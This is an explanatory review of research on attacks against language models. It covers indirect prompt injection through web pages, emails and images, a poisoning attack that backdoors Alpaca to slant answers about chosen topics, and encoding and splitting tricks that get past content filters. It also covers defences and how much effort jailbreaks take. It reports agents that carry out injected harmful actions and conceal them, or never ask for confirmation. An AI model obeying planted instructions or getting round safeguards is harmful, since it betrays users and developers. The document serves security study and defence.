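In all of these tests, the attacker was the user and the victim was the developer. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes indirect injection, in which the attacker puts the instruction in something the application will read later. For example, the user asks an innocent question, the application fetches a web page to answer it, and the model follows the attacker's instruction on that page. Here the victim is the user, who may never see the instruction.

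An attacker can plant instructions on a web page and wait for a search to find them, or email them to someone whose assistant reads incoming mail. Greshake and colleagues found that the Bing Chat sidebar followed instructions on a web page even when the text was invisible to the reader. A short injection can also contain an instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

Images can also carry instructions. Shayegani and colleagues report that both Bing and Google's Bard followed instructions written inside pictures. Attackers with white-box access have also hidden instructions in images and sound recordings without using readable words.

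The attacker can leave the details to the model. In one demonstration, the injected text contained instructions to suppress anything from the *New York Times* and convince the user that the newspaper was unreliable. The model generated the arguments and false evidence for them. Greshake and colleagues also described assistants that steal personal data or recommend fraudulent websites, and an email worm that makes each infected assistant send the injection to other people. They tested Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built themselves on GPT-4. These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed.

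People now use indirect injection outside the laboratory. *What is prompt injection?*, a Securelist article from the security company Kaspersky, describes job applications containing instructions for the screening software to rank the applicant first, much like the résumé example in the tutorial's opening slides. It also describes an advertisement on a freelancing site with an instruction for any AI assistant to reply like a pirate, so the advertiser can spot bots among the applicants.

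### Poisoned training data

An indirect attacker has to guess what the application will read. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* by tampering with the instruction-tuning data so that the model would behave as if a hidden instruction followed every question on a chosen topic.

To make the poisoned examples, the researchers collected questions about Joe Biden, added an instruction to be subtly negative, and had a stronger model answer them. They then deleted the instruction and paired the original questions with the slanted answers, so the resulting data contains no mention of the attack. A model trained on this data learns to answer such questions with the same slant.

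The attack targeted Alpaca, a small model trained on 52,000 examples. Replacing 52 of them (0.1%) raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%. Replacing only 26 raised it to 26%, and replacing 520 raised it to 44.5%, where the effect levelled off. With 520 replaced, negative answers rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI but only from 10% to 32% for abortion. Yan and colleagues suspect that abortion was harder because the pretraining data contained so much about it.

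They also trained Alpaca to insert a harmless line into Python programs, as a stand-in for malicious code. The attack began to work only when they poisoned at least 0.5% of the training data, and at 1% the line appeared in 39.6% of programs.

The poisoned answers were biased and lower in quality, which gave defenders a way to detect them. When Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the training examples and removed the poor ones, negative answers about Biden and OpenAI fell to about the level of a clean model. This defence worked less well for abortion, and an attacker who wrote better examples might get past it. Asking the finished model to avoid bias had almost no effect.

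The survey classes this attack as a form of prompt injection, but the name fits poorly because the model never treats data as an instruction while someone is using it. Yan and colleagues themselves say that "targeted poisoning" would be more exact. The attack is also harder to carry out, because the attacker has to get examples into a developer's training set. That is realistic when developers download public datasets or pay outsiders to write examples.

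### Databases, groups of agents and shared training

The tutorial's "additional attacks" involve models inside larger systems. Shayegani and colleagues called research on these attacks "relatively less advanced" in 2023, and the evidence in their survey is limited.

The clearest case is a chatbot that answers questions from a database. The model turns the user's question into a database command, other software runs the command, and the model puts the result into words. A user who can steer the model can therefore get it to write a command that deletes a table. An attacker can also store an instruction in the database and wait for the model to read it while answering another user's question. According to the survey, Pedro and colleagues (2023) succeeded in 60% of their attempts at this kind of indirect attack on one chatbot.

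Systems of several agents add another route, because one agent's output becomes another's input. An attacker who controls one agent can use it to inject text into the rest. The survey reports no measurements of this. Its section on multi-agent systems mostly covers federated learning, in which several parties train a model on their own data and a central server combines the results. A dishonest party can sabotage the training by sending bad updates, which has little to do with injected text. In the experiment the survey cites, one of seven parties sent random updates in each round, and the shared model's error rose sharply.

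### How often injection succeeds against agents

By 2026 the system around the model had become the main concern, because models now act as agents that read email, edit code and operate browsers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer didn't reveal it. For instance, an agent asked to check for urgent emails might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

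Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. But these rates include every practice attempt. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The correlation between a model's capability and its vulnerability was slight and could easily be due to chance, so the early pattern, in which better models were easier to hijack, no longer holds in any simple way.

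The attackers had unusual advantages, since they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they had only one turn to influence the agent, and a real attacker might have several.

Repeated attempts matter a great deal. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a different test, by the security firm Gray Swan, that used very strong attacks:

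| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The measured figures rise more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because the model resists some attacks almost every time and others hardly at all. Even so, a success rate under 5% rose above 50% for an attacker who kept trying.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

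Safeguards around the model can provide part of the protection in such products. Anthropic reported on its page about injection defences that, in its browser tests of Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. VentureBeat put the browser figure for Opus 4.8 before safeguards at about 31%. The tests may have counted success differently, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model had become weaker. VentureBeat also found that in mid-2026 OpenAI published a single injection score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, and Google published none for Gemini 3.

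Other tests from late 2026 are much less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average and made agents worse at their assigned tasks. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against the newer GPT-5.4 (12.6%), but least often against the small GPT-5-Nano (8.4%).

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that control robot arms, including several versions of GPT-6. Injections hidden in emails, suppliers' updates and the output of device software succeeded between 81.82% and 90.91% of the time. Those percentages match nine and ten successes out of eleven, so the experiment may have been small. No agent refused a task or asked for confirmation, even when the instruction was openly harmful.

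These rates can't be ranked together because the tests differ in attack strength, number of attempts and safeguards. Even a shared test can favour some models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, and warned that it may be less effective on other models because its makers had trained it against Claude models. A low rate on browser tasks is good evidence that a model resists attacks in a browser, but much weaker evidence that it would resist them when controlling a robot arm.

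### Two defences and their costs

One approach, which OpenAI researchers proposed in April 2024 as the "instruction hierarchy", is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. The developer outranks the user, and the user outranks anything the model reads from a web page or tool. Training uses examples in which these sources conflict, so that the model learns to ignore the lower-ranked instruction. Applications built on the model do not need to change.

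Some attacks still work against it. Willison, in *51 items tagged "promptinjection"*, quoted the researchers' conclusion that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks", and argued that an attacker facing lower odds will try harder. Dziemian and colleagues' competition included SecAlign 70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injection. It was in the group of open-weight models, which they found generally less robust than Claude and GPT.

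Ranking can also make an agent less useful, because people often want it to follow instructions in a document, such as the installation steps for a program. The model therefore can't ignore every command it reads and has to judge which ones serve the user's purpose. Attackers can exploit that judgement. In the competition, the harmful actions were deliberately close to the agent's real task.

The alternative is to design the system so that untrusted text can't trigger actions, even if the model is fooled. For the database chatbot, the developer can give the model a read-only account, so that no command it writes can delete a table. For an agent, the developer can split the work between two models. One reads the emails or web pages but has no tools and can only return data, such as the date of a meeting. The other decides which actions to take and sees only the user's request, so an instruction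 hidden in an email can't add an action to the plan.

Dziemian and colleagues call for defences of this kind, partly because one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models. If the separation is built correctly, it works even when the model fails to detect an attack, so it gives a much stronger guarantee than a low attack success rate.

Fixing an agent's plan in advance makes it less flexible. The agent can't read an error message and choose a new step, or carry out a list of jobs that someone has emailed to the user. Developers can loosen the rules by asking the user to approve risky actions, but people who see many such requests may approve them without reading them.

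The design also protects actions better than it protects information. The model without tools can still return a false date or a slanted summary. A shopping assistant that cannot buy anything could still read Charlie's product page and recommend the product to Bob.

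## What causes and defences did the tutorial offer, and how have they held up?

In the opening slides, the presenters describe adversarial examples as an apparently fundamental weakness of neural networks that researchers have not fixed in a decade of study. Their survey lists five possible causes. Two are practical: models are trained on too few attacks, and filters for harmful content become less reliable on long texts. The other three would make the weakness hard to remove even in principle.

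### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image classifiers can be fooled because they rely on real patterns that people can't see. For example, a faint texture might reliably separate photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, so a network learns to use it. But an attacker can reverse that texture with a change too small to notice.

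In one experiment, researchers altered pictures until a classifier put them in the wrong class, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. To a person, this training set would look mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. Yet the new network did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have carried real information about cats. In a second experiment, they removed the brittle patterns from the training pictures. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that the resulting networks resisted attacks better but were less accurate on ordinary photographs. If brittle patterns are useful, removing them makes a network less accurate.

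This would also explain why attacks transfer, since two networks trained on similar data would pick up the same brittle patterns. But the evidence comes from images, and Shayegani and colleagues extend the idea to language models without a comparable experiment on text. Suffixes did transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5, which fits the theory, but that could also be because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the image result itself by comparing how useful the brittle patterns are across training methods.

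### Why a rare behaviour can come back

The second argument is about safety training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two components:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

P₋ is badly behaved, P₊ is well behaved, and α is the weight of the bad one before anyone types a prompt. It's as if one of two writers had produced the text so far, and the model had to guess which one in order to continue it. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad writer are

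$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

An attacker therefore wants a prompt that the bad component is much more likely to produce than the good one. Suppose α is 0.001 and each added sentence is twice as likely under the bad component. Ten sentences multiply the odds by 1,024, raising them from 1:999 to about even. After 20 sentences, they are about 1,000:1 in favour of the bad component. If safety training cut α to one in a million, the attacker would need 20 sentences instead of 10 to reach even odds.

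In general, Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

β is the average evidence for the bad component in each sentence (log 2 in the example), and ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to that component's. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour ten times rarer adds only a few sentences. Other precautions also just lengthen the attack. If the developer has the model write 1,000 answers and shows only the best behaved, the attacker in the example needs about ten more sentences. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour helps in proportion to its length. Refusals earlier in a conversation count as evidence for the good component, so they help too.

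The proof requires that the bad component stay bad after any prompt, and that its text remain distinguishable from the good component's however long the prompt becomes. The second assumption is more doubtful. A model whose training data includes many attacks may learn that refusals often follow them. The attacker's sentences would then be about as likely under the good component as under the bad one, so adding more of them would no longer shift the odds toward the bad component.

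Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They couldn't extract its bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used the copy's text as prompts. The chat model began to behave like the copy within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. But they tested for disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from giving instructions for a weapon.

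Shayegani and colleagues report the theorem as proof that some prompt will always produce undesirable content "with a probability of 1". This overstates the result, which depends on the theorem's assumptions and only brings the model's behaviour close to that of the bad component. The theorem shows that such a prompt exists, but a real attacker has to find one without access to that component. It measures behaviour only in the next sentence, so it doesn't show that a long answer would be correct or useful. It also applies to the model alone, while a company can limit prompt length, check answers before users see them, and close accounts.

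### Why a filter can't be perfect

The third argument is about those checks, specifically filters that judge what a text means. If a user can decode an answer, the encoded version is as harmful as the plain one, but a filter without the code can't detect the harmful answer behind innocent-looking text. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) prove that, since any text could be an encoding of any other, a filter would have to block everything or allow everything to be certain of its decisions.

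A user can also split a harmful task into harmless parts, ask for each in a separate conversation, and combine the answers. No single answer breaks a rule, so even a perfect judge of individual answers would miss the attack. However, the user needs to know how the parts fit together.

The proof assumes that the model can apply the encoding without mistakes and that the filter has no information about it. In practice, models make mistakes, and the instructions for the encoding often appear in the same conversation. Glukhov and colleagues accept that developers can still reduce the risk. They recommend treating it as a computer security problem, by controlling who gets access and monitoring what users do. A product could also return only answers from an approved list, but this would make it much less useful.

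### The defences of 2023

Several of the survey's defences exploit a weakness of one kind of attack. A perplexity filter, for example, measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Zou and colleagues' suffixes look like gibberish, so they score high and a filter can reject them. But later programs generated suffixes that read naturally, and the role-play jailbreaks people shared online were in ordinary prose from the start.

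Erase-and-check, introduced in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), deletes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds a 15-token suffix to a harmful request, deleting the last 15 tokens leaves exactly the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the attack must fail, whatever the suffix.

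The price depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 50-token prompt and a suffix of up to 20 tokens, the filter runs 21 times: once on the whole prompt and once for each deletion. If the attacker can put up to three tokens anywhere, the procedure has to try every way of deleting up to three:

$$1 + 50 + \binom{50}{2} + \binom{50}{3} = 1 + 50 + 1{,}225 + 19{,}600 = 20{,}876$$

When Kumar and colleagues allowed for six tokens anywhere, a small, fast filter took 28 seconds per prompt on average.

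More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. For example, erase-and-check can make the safe question "How do I not poison my dog?" look harmful by deleting "not". With Llama 2 as the filter, the method passed 97% of safe prompts when it allowed for 20-token suffixes, but accuracy fell faster when it allowed for insertions elsewhere. A smaller filter, trained partly on shortened versions of safe prompts, did better.

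Erase-and-check's guarantee covers only the harmful requests that its filter recognises. Llama 2, used as the filter, recognised 92% of the plain harmful requests. The smaller filter recognised all 120 of its test requests, but these came from the same collection as its training examples. The guarantee also applies only to added tokens, so it does not cover requests that an attacker rewords or encodes.

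Output filters check the model's answer rather than the prompt, so they can work whatever the attacker did to the prompt. Early ones helped little. According to Shayegani and colleagues, three external safeguards cut the average success of jailbreaks shared online by only 3.2, 5.8 and 1.9 percentage points. The later version of the study by Shen and colleagues gives 9.1, 3.0 and 1.9 points. The test was partly unfair because moderation filters usually looked for subjects such as violence and self-harm, and some of the test questions were about other subjects.

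Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. Shayegani and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which one language model wrote test questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier then picked out tens of thousands of offensive replies. This is much cheaper than having people write every question, but it finds only faults that the questions provoke and the classifier recognises, and the developer still has to fix them.

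One defence is adversarial training, which adds attacks, paired with correct responses, to the training data. This makes sense if models fail because they saw too few attacks in training. Shayegani and colleagues left open whether it could produce a model that resists every attack. For models that take images, they found no established defences and suggested adapting those used for other models.

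### What happens when the attacker adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. A good score against a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

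Success rates also depend on how answers are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models. Attacks in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when the researchers judged answers by keywords, but 2.7% when another model scored them by stricter instructions. In a separate test, they sent each request 100 times with no attack. Half of the requests still succeeded at least once under the stricter scoring, so repeated attempts matter for jailbreaks as they do for prompt injection.

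### Filters that watch the whole conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a better filter against jailbreaks, built by Anthropic. It used two classifiers, one to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's answer. Anthropic trained them to recognise harmful content using artificial examples generated from a written set of rules. The classifiers blocked 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%.

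*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways past this kind of system. Attackers scattered pieces of a request through a long, harmless-looking text and had the model reassemble them, or had the model disguise its answer. These attacks are close to the splitting and re-encoding that Glukhov and colleagues had described, except that the pieces were in one conversation. The survey's warning about long texts also held up.

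However, when Cunningham and colleagues tried two of the attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The impossibility proof does not account for this loss of accuracy because it assumes a model that encodes perfectly.

Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This weakens the proof's other assumption, since the filter can now see the instructions for the disguise. The new classifier was expensive, so they put a cheap check in front of it. In the final version, the cheap check reads the internal activity of the model that is writing the answer, which the model has to compute anyway. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the expensive classifier. They compared four systems:

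| System | Computing cost (first = 100) | Serious flaws per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal check first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious flaw. An attack counted as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant a single method that worked on all eight questions.

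The reduction in computation is the clearest result. The improvement in security is less certain because so few flaws were found. The final system had one in about 198,000 attempts. That many attempts would have produced about four flaws at the first system's rate and about two at the second's, so the lower count could be partly luck. Refusals fell from the original 0.38% to 0.05%, but Anthropic's newer version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so the new design's improvement is smaller than that drop suggests. Some of the refused traffic may have been real attacks, so the rate of false refusals could be below 0.05%.

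Shayegani and colleagues called filtering a "somewhat limited defense mechanism". They were right that it isn't fail-safe, since experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table. But they underestimated how much it could improve. The filters of 2023 barely reduced attack success, while people needed many hours to find a serious flaw in these newer filters, at least on a narrow set of subjects.

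### How much work a jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, so the useful measure is how much effort it takes to break one. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of harmful request. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

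Protection also varied within a single model. Davies's team needed about 5 hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to get it to help with other kinds of harm. Models with openly released weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the gains to effort and investment, including separate classifiers and extra training. This supports the argument by Wei and colleagues that size alone wouldn't make models safe.

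The differences between companies were just as large in 2026. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. A well-funded group could afford $14,000, but many casual attackers would give up before spending that much.

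This record fits Wolf and colleagues' conclusion that reducing a behaviour leaves a way to bring it back, but it doesn't confirm their explanation. Their theorem doesn't predict that the attacker's effort would rise from minutes to hours, because it concerns the length of a prompt, not how hard it is to find.

Even strong safeguards can fail soon after release. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from using it because a jailbreak had exposed its hacking abilities, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from other users, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after dealing with the jailbreak, so FAR.AI's good result later that month doesn't show how well the original safeguards worked. Anthropic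 offered Claude Mythos, the version without those safeguards, only to trusted organisations. This kind of access control, which Glukhov and colleagues had recommended in 2023, doesn't depend on a filter recognising every harmful request.
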